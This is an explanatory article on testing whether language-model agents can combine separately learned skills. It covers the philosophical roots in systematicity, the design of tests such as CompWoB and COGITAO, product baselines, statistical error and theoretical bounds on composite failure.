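# Testing whether language-model agents can combine skills they learned separately

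## What the test is and why it is used

A compositional generalisation test measures whether a system that has learned several skills separately can use them together. Language-model agents are programs that act on a computer under the direction of a large language model. In a typical test, developers train an agent on three small web-page tasks: ticking the right checkboxes, entering a password into a form, and closing a dialog box. Each task has its own page during training, so the agent never practises combining them. The testers then put two of the tasks on one page, join their instructions with the words "and then", and count how often the agent completes both. Afterwards, they repeat the test with all three tasks.

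In *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) built the three-part version from tasks in MiniWoB, a standard collection of simulated web pages. It is one of 50 combined tasks in their test set, CompWoB. An episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, fails if any part of it fails, so an agent that writes the requested email without first logging in gets no credit for the email.

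Researchers compare this score with the agent's score on the single tasks. The difference is the composition gap, and they usually take a large gap to mean that the agent learned the separate skills but not how to combine them. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), which applies the same design to robot arms, one robot-control model scored 83.3% on single skills and completed 15.8% of the unseen combinations. It is hard to tell from two such scores how much of the gap comes from having to combine skills and how much comes from other differences between the single and combined tasks.

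### Terms

The agent in the checkbox example works in a loop. At each step, the language model receives the instruction, the current page's HTML code and a record of its earlier actions. It then outputs one action (click, move or type) and the page element to act on. The page changes and the loop repeats until the agent presses a final button or runs out of steps. The scaffold is the software that runs this loop and manages the model's prompts, tools, memory and calls. Some authors call it a "harness" instead, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) starts from the confusion over the two words. The scaffold matters here because it affects the agent's score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

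An atomic skill is a unit of behaviour that a study treats as indivisible and can train and score on its own, such as filling in a password form. A composite task requires two or more atomic skills, and one that requires *k* skills is called a *k*-way combination. A held-out combination never appears in training, although each of its skills does.

Testers can hold out combinations of skills in two ways. In an atoms-only split, training covers individual skills, or atoms, but no composite tasks. In a some-combinations split, training includes certain combinations and the test uses others, or larger ones. For example, an agent might train on checkboxes-then-password and password-then-dialog, then be tested on checkboxes-then-dialog. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, concludes that models need to know the atoms but must also be trained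 on some combinations of them before they can recombine them in deeper ones. If this also holds for agents, the same agent design could fail after atoms-only training and succeed after some-combinations training.

Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing model to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Some studies do no training and instead put worked examples of the single skills into the prompt.

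### Origins in semantics and the philosophy of mind

The word "compositional" comes from the study of meaning. According to the principle of compositionality, what a phrase or sentence means depends only on what its parts mean and how they are put together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) treats this as a presupposition of most current work in semantics. The principle is appealing because it explains how people understand sentences they have never met before. Writers often credit it to the logician Gottlob Frege, but Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that Frege never stated it outright and that his former student Rudolf Carnap was the first to do so.

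Russin and colleagues also retell a 1985 thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that is very nearly the modern test. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences. One speaker knows the meanings of the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has learned the meaning of each sentence as a separate fact. The two behave identically on those 100 sentences. Evans suggested introducing a new name in a single new sentence and seeing whether the speaker then understands the name with the other nine predicates. Only the speaker who knows the rule will, because the other has learned nothing that applies to those nine sentences.

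In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used this kind of observation to argue against neural networks. A traveller can learn any line of a phrase book without learning the next, but every native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity. They argue that thought has it too, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explain this by proposing that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs.

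The neural networks of the time had no such parts, and nothing in their design prevented a network from representing one of the two thoughts without the other. They therefore allowed for "punctate" minds, collections of unrelated abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn maintain we never find. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that an engineer can always build a network that has both thoughts. They answered that this only stipulates systematicity, and that a theory of the mind still has to supply the mechanism that makes every mind systematic.

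The argument drew many objections. David Chalmers objected in 1993, as Russin and colleagues recount, that it rests on features every network shares, so it would deny systematicity even to networks that implement a classical symbol-processing system. All sides agree that such networks are possible. The dispute continues. Russin and colleagues think modern networks have plausibly matched the behaviour in question. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, answer that the challenge was always to explain systematicity, since nobody denied that a network could behave systematically. They also retested a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as meeting the challenge, and found that it behaved unsystematically even on many problems of the kind it had trained on.

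Agent tests take from this debate a pattern of behaviour to look for, but they do not settle what explains it. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, explain why it is unsafe to infer a system's internal representations from its behaviour. A system may score well by using a shortcut, as other researchers argued about SCAN, an early text benchmark. It may also have well-structured representations and still score badly because some other component interferes before the output. Most developers can tolerate this ambiguity because what they need to know is how the system behaves.

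### Reasons for training on parts and testing on wholes

The simplest reason for the test is that even a small set of skills can be combined in many ways. MiniWoB has about 104 base tasks, which give 104 × 103 / 2 = 5,356 pairs and 104 × 103 × 102 / 6 = 182,104 triples, or 187,460 combinations in all. (Furuta and colleagues print 185,460, apparently a slip.) If order matters, so that password-then-dialog and dialog-then-password count as different tasks, the triples alone exceed a million. Many combinations would make no sense as web pages, and Furuta and colleagues picked their 50 by hand, checking that each was feasible and realistic. But even if only one in a hundred of the 187,460 were worth having, nearly 1,900 would remain, with no task longer than three parts.

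If an agent that learns skills separately can also combine them, a developer can teach it 104 skills and get thousands of combinations. Otherwise, the developer must either train it on combinations too or accept that most of them will be unreliable.

The design also helps identify why an agent fails. When an agent fails on a copy of a real website, the cause could be a cluttered page, an ambiguous instruction or a skill that the agent never had. Furuta and colleagues observed in 2023 that agents at the time succeeded in at most 5–10% of episodes on Mind2Web, a benchmark drawn from real websites, and in about 15% on WebArena, a similar benchmark. Such low success rates made it hard to tell what caused the errors. They therefore combined base tasks that agents could already do, so that a failure on the combined task would suggest that the agent had trouble combining them.

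Failure on the combined task clearly indicates a problem with combining skills only when the agent performs each skill almost perfectly on its own. An agent that succeeds at each of three skills nine times in ten would complete all three in about 73% of episodes even if combining them added no difficulty. Testers therefore compare the combined score with the product of the success rates on the individual skills.

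Another reason for the test is that users of a deployed agent ask for things nobody foresaw. Furuta and colleagues argue that a company cannot prepare prompts and worked examples for every request in advance, nor let the agent learn by trial and error on paying customers. They therefore test "zero-shot", with no example of the combined task in either the training data or the prompt. Developers want to use the results to predict how an agent will handle requests that nobody has tried. If scores on combined tasks follow in some regular way from scores on single skills, then measuring the single skills gives some evidence about those requests. If they do not, an agent can pass every single-skill check and the developer will still know rather little about how it will handle a request that combines three skills.

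### What a third skill adds

A two-way task contains one handover, the point where the agent finishes one skill and starts the next from whatever state the first has left behind. A three-way task contains two, so testers can check whether the loss from combining skills stays fixed or grows. Suppose an agent scores ten points lower on pairs than its solo rates predict. Results on pairs alone can't show whether the loss comes from the unfamiliar form of the instruction, with its "and then", or from a risk that each handover carries. A third skill should add little to the loss if the instruction is the cause, but if each handover carries its own risk, the loss should grow with every added skill.

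Adding a third skill also makes the episode longer. CompWoB episodes, which combine two to eight base tasks, average 7.2 steps, compared with 3.6 in MiniWoB. An agent that makes a mistake on a small share of its steps will fail more often in longer episodes, whatever tasks they contain. An early mistake can also cause later steps to fail, because each action changes the state from which the next one starts. Anthropic gives this as one reason agents are harder to evaluate than models that answer once.

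Length generalisation is success on tasks with more steps than any in training. It is a different ability from recombining known parts. Philosophers and linguists have long distinguished the two, calling the first productivity and the second systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to argue from systematicity because it does not require assuming that sentences can be unlimited in length. An agent trained only on single skills or pairs needs both abilities in a test that combines three skills.

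The effect of a task's length can be separated from the effect of having to combine skills. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models exercises with data structures, such as lists and search trees. Some tasks were long but required only repeated insertions, while others also required switching between insertions and deletions. Accuracy dropped much more sharply on sequences than on single operations, even when every operation was an insertion, so length alone hurts performance. Without a control of this kind, a poor score on a task that combines three skills cannot be attributed entirely to the difficulty of combining them.

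### The choice of atoms

The test assumes that the skills the experimenter treats as basic are also basic units for the model, but nothing guarantees this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states, "Compositionality itself does not dictate what the parts are". A linguist, for example, may treat "sleeps" as one unit or as "sleep" plus a present tense.

Studies of agents and language models differ widely in what they treat as an atomic skill, and what one study trains as an atom, another could fairly describe as a composite task. Furuta and colleagues treat an entire web task as the atom, and their password task already involves clicking a field, typing the password, clicking a second field and typing it again. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), where agents make target items by chaining recipes, treats a single valid step as the atom. He and colleagues use one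 operation on a data structure.

If an agent's skills are not divided the way the tester assumes, the test result can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the agent has learned "type the password, then press Submit" as a single habit. On a combined page, it presses Submit too early and the episode ends with the dialog still open. This looks like a failure to combine skills, but the agent never learned password-filling as a separate skill. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a similar case in language: knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket", because the words do not contribute their usual meanings to the idiom.

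The opposite error is to conclude that an agent has combined skills when it has only recognised a familiar task. Furuta and colleagues say that their checkbox, password and dialog task resembles the login page of an internet bank. A model that saw many such pages in its original training may have learned the whole sequence as one unit, even if the combination was held out of later training.

Russin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how networks learn. Training produces whatever internal features help with the task, and these need not match the features a theorist would name. Vegner and colleagues raise a related objection to a definition of compositional behaviour that McCurdy and colleagues put to language researchers in 2024. Under that definition, a model behaves compositionally if it tends to get the whole right given that it gets the human-defined parts right. Vegner and colleagues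 argue that nobody can judge whether a model has recombined its parts without a clear account of what the parts are and the contexts in which they appeared during training.

Reasoning tasks are especially hard to divide into separate skills, because the skills are latent and hard to define. Partly for this reason, He and colleagues chose data structures. Building a search tree plainly consists of repeated insertions, so the tester's division of the task is at least explicit, although the model may still divide it differently.

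## How a combination score is computed and what to compare it with

Suppose a tester has taught a web agent twelve skills, including ticking checkboxes, entering a password and closing a dialog box. Twelve skills give 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 unordered pairs and 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 triples. The agent succeeds in 95% of attempts at each skill alone, 80% of attempts at pairs and 55% of attempts at triples. How poor the pair and triple scores are depends on how the tester built the test and what they compare the scores with.

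### Building the test

The tester first has to choose the atoms. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) offers two useful rules for this. It generates puzzles in which a model must apply transformations, such as moving or rotating, to coloured objects on a grid. Each of its 28 transformations must work in combination with every other, and none may be equivalent to a combination of others. The first rule ensures that a model could in principle solve every pair, and the second keeps composites from being trained as atoms. Web skills often break the first rule. For example, a task that ends by logging the user out can't come before one that needs the account.

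The result also depends on how finely the tester divides a task. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tests language models on the intermediate steps of maths problems and then on the whole problems, and classes each failure partly by whether the model could solve every step separately. A second set of breakdowns had more steps, and the models solved these less often when tested on them separately. Such a breakdown means that fewer failures count as failures to combine and more count as inability to do a step, even though the model and the problem are the same.

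The next step is to check that the agent learned each skill. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) trains a small block of input for each skill and places the blocks in front of a frozen language model. In its record-editing tasks, a pair counts only if the model reaches 90% on each skill alone, which left 20 of 30 pairs for the two smaller models and all 30 for the largest. Such a threshold excludes unlearned skills, but a baseline is still needed because errors add up across skills that barely pass.

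A skill that passes its solo test can also fail in new surroundings, even when it doesn't have to be combined with another skill. The same study put a gap of 20 empty positions between a skill's block and its input. All 66 trained copies of the skills had shown their effect at least 80% of the time when tested alone, but with the gap, 63 of them showed it less than 20% of the time. A fairer solo test for a web agent would ask it to do one task on a page that also displays the other tasks.

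The choice of split follows. COGITAO has three settings for combinations:

- C1 trains on single transformations and some pairs, and tests on other pairs.
- C2 trains on pairs only, and tests on other pairs made from the same transformations.
- C3 trains on single transformations and pairs, and tests on triples.

All three splits include some combinations in training, so COGITAO's results don't show what happens when a model trains only on atoms. In C2, the model never practises a transformation by itself, so it has to work out what each one does from the pairs before it can reuse it. C3 also requires length generalisation.

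With the twelve web skills, an atoms-only design would train the agent on 12 tasks and test it on all 286 combinations. A some-combinations design might add 33 of the pairs to training and test on the other 33 pairs and all 220 triples. If the tester picks the 33 training pairs at random, about 26 of the triples will contain only trained pairs, about 26 will contain no trained pair, and the rest will be mixed. Reporting these groups separately shows whether the agent does better where it has practised more of the handovers, which a single average would hide.

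### Joining and scoring the skills

The two tasks may be independent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, put two unrelated maths problems in one prompt and required both answers to be right. Tasks may also run in sequence and share a state, as in CompWoB, where the agent starts the dialog box task with the page as the password task left it. Or one task's output can feed the next. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) chains school maths problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next.

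The effect of an early mistake depends on how the tasks are combined. When they are side by side, the agent fails only the task in which it made the mistake. When they are in sequence, the mistake may leave the agent on a page from which the next task is harder or impossible. When the second task uses the output of the first, a wrong first answer almost always makes the final answer wrong, even if the agent does the second task perfectly.

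The order of the skills can also affect the score. *When Skills Fail to Compose* uses operations on strings of digits. For example, shifting 26647378 one place to the left gives 66473782, and then swapping neighbouring digits gives 66747328. The researchers repeated the protocol of an earlier study, which had pooled the two orders of each pair, but they scored each order separately. Scores were 12.5–13.6% in one order and 44.0–89.8% in the other. They also dropped pairs whose second operation doesn't visibly change the output, because a model that skipped it would still have got full marks.

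The combined task also needs a fair budget. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, a run that answers both problems has a limit of 10,240 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the procedure that solves them in stages has that limit for each. Some failures on the pair may therefore occur because the model runs out of tokens. A web agent can likewise run out of steps if the tester keeps the step limit fixed while the episode grows from one task to three.

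Most tests use all-or-nothing scoring. COGITAO, for example, accepts an answer only if every cell of the grid is right. Partial credit, such as a third of a point for each completed skill in a triple, shows how far failed episodes got, but it needs a different baseline. If combining skills didn't lower the success rate on each one, the average partial score would equal the average solo rate, here 95%, however many skills the task had. An all-or-nothing score of 55% on triples could correspond to a partial score from 55%, if the failed episodes complete no skills, to 85%, if they all complete two of the three.

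Counting the best of several attempts changes the baseline again. If two independent skills each succeed half the time and the agent gets two attempts, each skill succeeds at least once with probability 75%, and the product is 56.25%. But a single attempt has to complete both skills, which happens 25% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the two attempts does so is 1 − 0.75² = 43.75%. Liu and colleagues prove that the composite score falls short of the product in this way whenever there is more than one attempt and neither skill is certain to succeed or fail. The tester can get the right baseline by multiplying the single-attempt rates first and then allowing for retries.

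### Four readings of one result

The twelve-skill agent's results look different under each of four measures. The table's calculation of conditional success assumes that the agent's solo successes are independent.

| Measure | Calculation | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition gap | solo score minus combination score | 15 points | 40 points |
| Ratio to the product baseline | combination score divided by the product of the solo rates | 80 / 90.3 = 0.89 | 55 / 85.7 = 0.64 |
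| Conditional success | share solved, among combinations whose every part the agent solved alone | between 78% and 89% | between 47% and 64% |
| Implied per-skill rate | *k*th root of the combination score | 89.4% | 81.9% |

The composition gap is the easiest measure to compute and the easiest to misread. It includes the ordinary accumulation of errors. Even if combining skills added no errors, independent skills with 95% success rates would give a gap of about 5 points on pairs and 9 on triples. The term is also easy to confuse with "compositionality gap", which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) uses for the share of examples in which a model gets both parts right and the whole wrong. For the pairs here, that share could be from 10% to 20%.

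Dividing by the product baseline removes the ordinary accumulation of errors. The baseline is 0.95² = 90.3% for pairs and 0.95³ = 85.7% for triples. A ratio of 1 means that combining the skills caused no more failures than the solo rates predict. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* uses the same product as its expected score, and Furuta and colleagues found that the product correlates with success across CompWoB's tasks (R = 0.691). This correlation doesn't mean that the scores match the product, since they could rise and fall with it and still be far below it.

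The tester should multiply the skills' separate success rates for each combination, then average the products, rather than multiply the average success rates. Suppose eleven skills succeed every time and the twelfth succeeds 40% of the time. The mean is 95%, so multiplying averages gives a baseline of about 90% for pairs. But if the tester picks 20 pairs and 10 of them include the weak skill, the correct baseline is 70%. A score of 70% would then show no loss from combining.

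Measuring conditional success requires matched items. For each combined page, the tester also gives the agent each task alone, with the same password and the same checkboxes, and then counts only the pages for which the agent solved every task alone. Average scores aren't enough to compute conditional success. If the solo successes are independent, the agent solves both tasks alone for about 903 of 1,000 pairs. Its 800 successes on the combined pages could all be among those 903, which would make conditional success 89%. But as many as 97 of the 800 could be outside the 903, which would make it 78%.

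*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gives a small example of how conditional success can differ when the averages are the same. An image-reading model answers four questions. It gets questions 1 and 2 right when only the picture is altered, and 1 and 3 right when only the wording is altered. When both are altered, it might get 1 and 3 right, or 2 and 3. The average is 50% either way, but question 1 is the only one it passed in both separate tests, so its conditional success is 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

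This measure comes closest to testing whether an agent can combine what it can already do. *One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) applies it to robot decisions. Failures can be sorted in the same way, by whether the model could do each step alone. In *AgentCoMa* (2025), whose problems need one commonsense step and one arithmetic step, the model could do both steps alone in about three-quarters of the failures.

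But 100% is the wrong target for an agent whose results vary from run to run. Suppose the twelve-skill agent has a 95% chance at every task on every attempt. Having once solved both halves of a page wouldn't change its chances on the next attempt, so its conditional success on pairs would be 90.3% even if combining tasks added no difficulty. Repeated attempts help show how many failures are due to chance. When Wan and Wang reran the combined tests that two of their models had failed, the models failed about 90% of them again, while at most 0.6% of comparable passes turned into failures. Chance could therefore explain only a small part of what they found.

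The *k*th root of the score on tasks that combine *k* skills is the success rate each skill would need on its own to produce that score, if the skills were independent and equally reliable. Pairs and triples can then be compared directly. In the example, the root falls from 95% for single skills to 89.4% for pairs and 81.9% for triples, so the loss per skill grows as the agent combines more skills.

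Some of that growth is arithmetic, because a pair has one handover and a triple has two. If each handover succeeded 88.6% of the time, as the pairs suggest, triples would score 85.7% × 0.886² = 67.4%. The implied per-skill rate would then fall to 87.7%, even though the handovers were just as reliable as before. The observed triple score of 55% is lower than 67.4%, so either the second handover is less reliable than the first, or longer episodes themselves lower the success rate.

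### What holds without independence

The product baseline assumes that failures at different skills are independent, which may well be false. A cluttered page can make every task on it harder, so failures cluster in the same episodes and more episodes have none than the baseline predicts. Failures can also overlap less than the baseline predicts, for example if one skill is harder on long pages and another is harder on short ones.

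The solo rates still limit the score, provided that combining skills doesn't change each skill's own rate. Each skill in the example fails 5% of the time. The agent fails 5% of both pairs and triples if the failures always coincide, and 10% of pairs and 15% of triples if they never do. With free combination, the score must lie between 90% and 95% for pairs and between 85% and 95% for triples. In general, the upper limit is the lowest solo rate, and the lower limit is the sum of the solo rates minus (*k* − 1), or zero if that is negative.

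The observed 80% and 55% are 10 and 30 percentage points below the lower limits. Combining the skills reduced the agent's success rate by at least that much, whatever the pattern of its failures. The argument works because the solo rates are high. At 60% per skill, if combining skills caused no extra failures, the success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60% on pairs and from zero to 60% on triples. The product baselines of 36% and 21.6% would then depend almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

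Testers can also measure a baseline directly. *When Skills Fail to Compose* ran its skills in two separate model calls, passing the first call's output to the second. Average accuracy across the models was 88.2–100%, compared with at most 7.6% when a single call had to use both skills. The comparison isn't quite fair, because two calls give the model more computation and a written intermediate result. But it tests the second skill on the first skill's actual output, whereas ordinary solo tests use fresh inputs.

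### Ceilings and floors

Scores close to 100% or to zero distort all four measures. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 20 solo attempts, the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives a standard error of zero, as though the agent's true rate were certain to be 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using that formula for small tests and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 84% to 100%. If the true rate for each of three such skills were 84%, which is unlikely but possible, the product baseline for the triple would be 59% instead of 100%.

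A ceiling can also hide a difference in skill. On a page with a single text box, an agent that reads the labels and one that types into the first box it finds will both score 100%. The second agent fails when a combined page has three boxes. Each measure would count this as a failure to combine skills, even though the agent had never learned to find the right box.

The drop in score from familiar tasks to new combinations can be misleading when scores on the new combinations are near zero. In COGITAO's setting C1, the weakest model scored 16.5% on tasks like those in training and 0.0% on new pairs, while the best scored 81.0% and 0.1%. The weakest model dropped 16.5 points and the best dropped 80.9, so by this measure the weakest generalises far better, although both failed on almost all the new pairs.

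The ratio becomes unstable when scores are close to zero. With solo rates of 30%, the product baseline for triples is 2.7%, so one extra success in 100 episodes raises the ratio by 0.37. Conditional success has the same weakness, because only about 3 triples in 100 would qualify. Taking the *k*th root makes very low scores look much better, since a score of 1% on triples becomes a rate of 21.5% per skill. When scores are this low, it is better to report the number of successes and make the task easier.

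### Sampling error over combinations

A test with few combinations gives an uncertain average, even if the tester runs each one many times. Suppose the tester runs ten of the 220 triples. The agent's true success rate varies across triples with a standard deviation of 30 points, so the standard error of the average is at least 30 / √10 = 9.5 points. It would be about 15.7 points with one episode per triple, 10.3 with ten, and 9.6 with a hundred, so episodes beyond the first ten or so per triple add little precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the general rule that repeated answers to the same question reduce the variance within questions, but only adding questions reduces the variance between them.

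A standard deviation of 30 points between tasks is realistic. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, five times on each of 50 computer tasks. The model solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five and six tasks never, so the standard deviation between tasks was about 33 points. Repeat runs added almost no information, because the agent nearly always got the same result on the same task.

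Treating the 1,000 episodes from ten triples as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, about six times too small. According to a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, the true variance is larger than this calculation implies by a factor of 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of measurements on each unit and ρ is the correlation between them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, applies the formula to repeated measurements. In the example, ρ is 0.36 and the factor is about 37, so the 1,000 episodes are worth about 27 independent ones. Treating related measurements as independent is also common outside agent tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

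With only ten triples, a 95% interval around the 55% runs from about 34% to 76%. The agent would score at least 85% if combining skills caused no extra failures. The interval excludes that figure, so combining skills does lower the agent's performance. But the interval includes the 67.4% that equally reliable handovers would give, so the tester can't tell whether handovers become less reliable as the task grows, which was the reason for testing triples.

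Even this interval is probably too narrow, because combinations that share a skill are not independent. Twelve skills yield at most four triples with no skill in common, so in any set of ten triples, some must share a skill. Each skill occurs in 55 of the 220 possible triples, so if one skill always fails when combined with others, a quarter of all triples will score zero. For this reason, *When Skills Fail to Compose* warns against treating its pairs as independent replications.

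The standard remedy for grouped questions, a clustered standard error, doesn't fit well because it assumes each item belongs to one group, and a triple belongs to three. It is also unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of roughly 50, and Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered intervals on small tests contain the true value too rarely. A mixed model is more suitable. It estimates both the average score and how much scores vary across skills and combinations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model of this kind for comparing several systems on the same grouped questions. A cruder check is to leave out each skill in turn, along with every triple that contains it, and see how much the average changes.

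How much of this matters depends on whether the claim is about the tested skills or about web skills in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST adds in its announcement, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Running all 220 triples many times measures precisely how this agent combines these twelve skills, but a claim about web skills in general would still rest on a sample of twelve.

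Comparisons between agents can be more precise than the scores themselves. If two agents are tested on the same ten triples, the tester can calculate the difference between their scores on each triple and average the differences. Miller recommends this because models tend to find the same questions hard. A correlation of 0.5 between the agents' scores reduces the standard error of the difference from 13.4 points to 9.5. If the agents are also trained as part of the experiment, results may vary between training runs, so COGITAO averages results over five choices of transformations with three runs each.

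### Choosing which combinations to test

Software testers have long faced the same problem of too many combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and three or more cause progressively fewer. A program might crash only when the altitude is zero and the volume is low, for example. A test set that includes every pair of settings at least once would expose that fault without trying every possible configuration. A set that does this for every group of *t* settings has full *t*-way coverage, and testers call the resulting table a covering array. (Coverage here is a property of the tests, not of the training data.)

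The saving can be large even when many combinations are impossible, as on web pages. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 9 of 34 valid tests together contain every valid pair. For the twelve skills, 24 triples can include all 66 pairs. This is the minimum, because each skill must be paired with eleven others, at two per triple. Each skill must therefore appear in at least six triples, which requires at least 12 × 6 / 3 = 24 triples. If order matters, 132 of the 1,320 ordered triples can include every ordered pair in every pair of positions.

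Coverage is also a way to judge an existing test set. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes how to measure it for any set of tests, even one designed without coverage in mind. A test of ten triples contains at most 30 of the 66 pairs, so it leaves more than half of them untried.

Full pair coverage gives less assurance for language models than for ordinary software. An agent may fail a pair on one page and pass it on another, so testing each pair once can miss the problem. Wan and Wang compared ways of choosing 25 combinations of picture and wording changes to find questions that a model passed under each change alone but failed under some combination. On two of their models, sets with full pair coverage found 53–57% of those questions. Testing the most severe changes first found 65–68%, and an order based on other models' failures found about 80%. Such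 an order is good for finding faults, but it overstates the average failure rate because it puts the hardest cases first. To estimate the average over all 220 triples, the tester needs a random sample or a balanced one, such as 24 triples in which every skill appears six times.

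## What theory says skill on the parts implies for the whole

Several theoretical papers analyze what a developer can conclude about composite tasks without the product baseline's assumption that skills fail independently. This depends mostly on which situations the training data contain.

### Tasks as graphs of skills

He et al. draw a task as a graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the second needs the first one's output. One of their examples is a binary search tree, a structure that keeps smaller numbers to the left of larger ones. The model starts with an empty tree and must insert 5, insert 2, insert 8, delete 2 and insert 3. The graph is a line of five nodes, because each operation changes the tree that the previous one produced.

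The graphs fall into three levels of difficulty:

- **Level I** repeats one skill in a chain, such as five insertions in a row. The model has to stay correct for longer than in a single task.
- **Level II** mixes skills in a chain, so the model must also switch between them and work from whatever a different skill has left behind. The checkbox, password and dialog task belongs here if the instruction fixes the order.
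- **Level III** has branches that merge. For example, an agent might look up two fares on separate pages and then enter the cheaper one in a form. It has to keep the first fare in mind during the second lookup and then use both.

### From atomic error to composite failure

A decision context, as He and colleagues define it, is the set of skill uses that are ready to carry out at a given point in a task, together with their inputs. After the three insertions above, the only item in this set is deleting 2 from the tree that holds 5, 2 and 8. A separate exercise in which the model must delete 2 from the same tree has the same decision context. A step in the middle of a composite task can therefore match an atomic training example exactly.

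The atomic error is the model's average error rate over the contexts in atomic training, weighted by how often each one occurs there. He and colleagues use it to limit the chance of failing a composite task:

1. If the model fails, it must have made a first mistake at some step. The chance of failure is therefore at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the first mistake happens there.
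2. The chance that the first mistake happens at a given step is at most the error rate at that step when everything before it has gone right.
3. That error rate is an average over the contexts that can arise at the step, weighted by how often each one does.
4. For each context, add its weights across all the steps and divide the total by its share of atomic training. The largest of these ratios is the coverage factor. No context counts for more than this many times its weight in the atomic error.

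The chance of failure is therefore at most the coverage factor times the atomic error. The coverage factor is at least the number of steps, provided the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. For example, the weights add up to 1 at each step, so over three steps they total 3, while the shares of atomic training total 1. At least one context must therefore have a ratio of weight to training share of 3 or more.

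Suppose the atomic error is 1% and the task has three steps. If atomic training contains the contexts in the same proportions as the composite task, the coverage factor is 3 and the model fails at most 3% of the time. The arithmetic of solo rates gives the same worst case, which occurs when failures at different skills never coincide.

Now suppose that the third step always presents a dialog box over a completed form, and that only 2% of atomic training looks like this. The coverage factor is 1 / 0.02 = 50, so the limit on failures rises to 50%. The model can reach this limit. If it fails half the time in this context and never elsewhere, its atomic error is still 1%, but it fails half of the composite tasks. If the context never occurs in atomic training, mistakes there don't affect the atomic error, and the bound no longer limits failures on the composite task.

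He and colleagues also prove that no limit can depend on atomic error alone. In their example, a model inserts the numbers from 1 to *T* into a list and gets only the last insertion wrong. With 100 insertions, its atomic error is 1%, but it fails every time. The product baseline predicts success in about 37% of attempts.

The bound assumes that the model makes mistakes equally often in a given context, whether that context is a separate task or part of a longer one. He and colleagues call the guarantee "optimistic" for this reason. Most of the trained skills in *When Skills Fail to Compose* would violate this assumption, because they stopped working when a short gap separated them from their input.

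Moving up a level tends to increase the coverage factor. In Level II, a skill often receives input from another skill, and atomic training may rarely include such input. Level III creates contexts that no atomic task can contain. For example, before the agent has looked up either fare, it must choose which to look up first, whereas an atomic task offers only one thing to do. An agent with perfect atomic scores could still fail at that choice.

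### From composite success back to the parts

It is easier to infer skill on the parts from skill on the whole. Suppose an agent fails 10% of composite tasks, and a mistake on the first step always makes the whole task fail. The agent then makes a mistake on the first step in at most 10% of tasks, however long the tasks are. This fits the training experiments by He and colleagues, in which practice on composite tasks improved atomic skills more reliably than practice on atomic skills improved composite performance.

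The argument holds only if each composite task has only one possible first step and mistakes on that step cannot be repaired. To apply the result to separate atomic tasks, the tester must also assume that the agent does equally well in both settings and that the first steps include the atomic situations of interest. If three skills appear in random order, closing the dialog box comes first in a third of tasks. All the failures could be in that third, so the agent's error rate on the dialog box could be as high as 30%. If the dialog box never comes first, the argument sets no limit on that error rate.

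### Skills and the routing between them

An agent may know every skill a task requires and still pass the wrong information from one to the next. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* therefore treats routing, the choice of which earlier result to use next, as something a model must learn separately from skills. For example, someone solving a pair of equations might derive *x* = 2*y* + 1 from the first. Routing is the decision to use this expression in the second equation, and substitution is the skill needed to carry it out.

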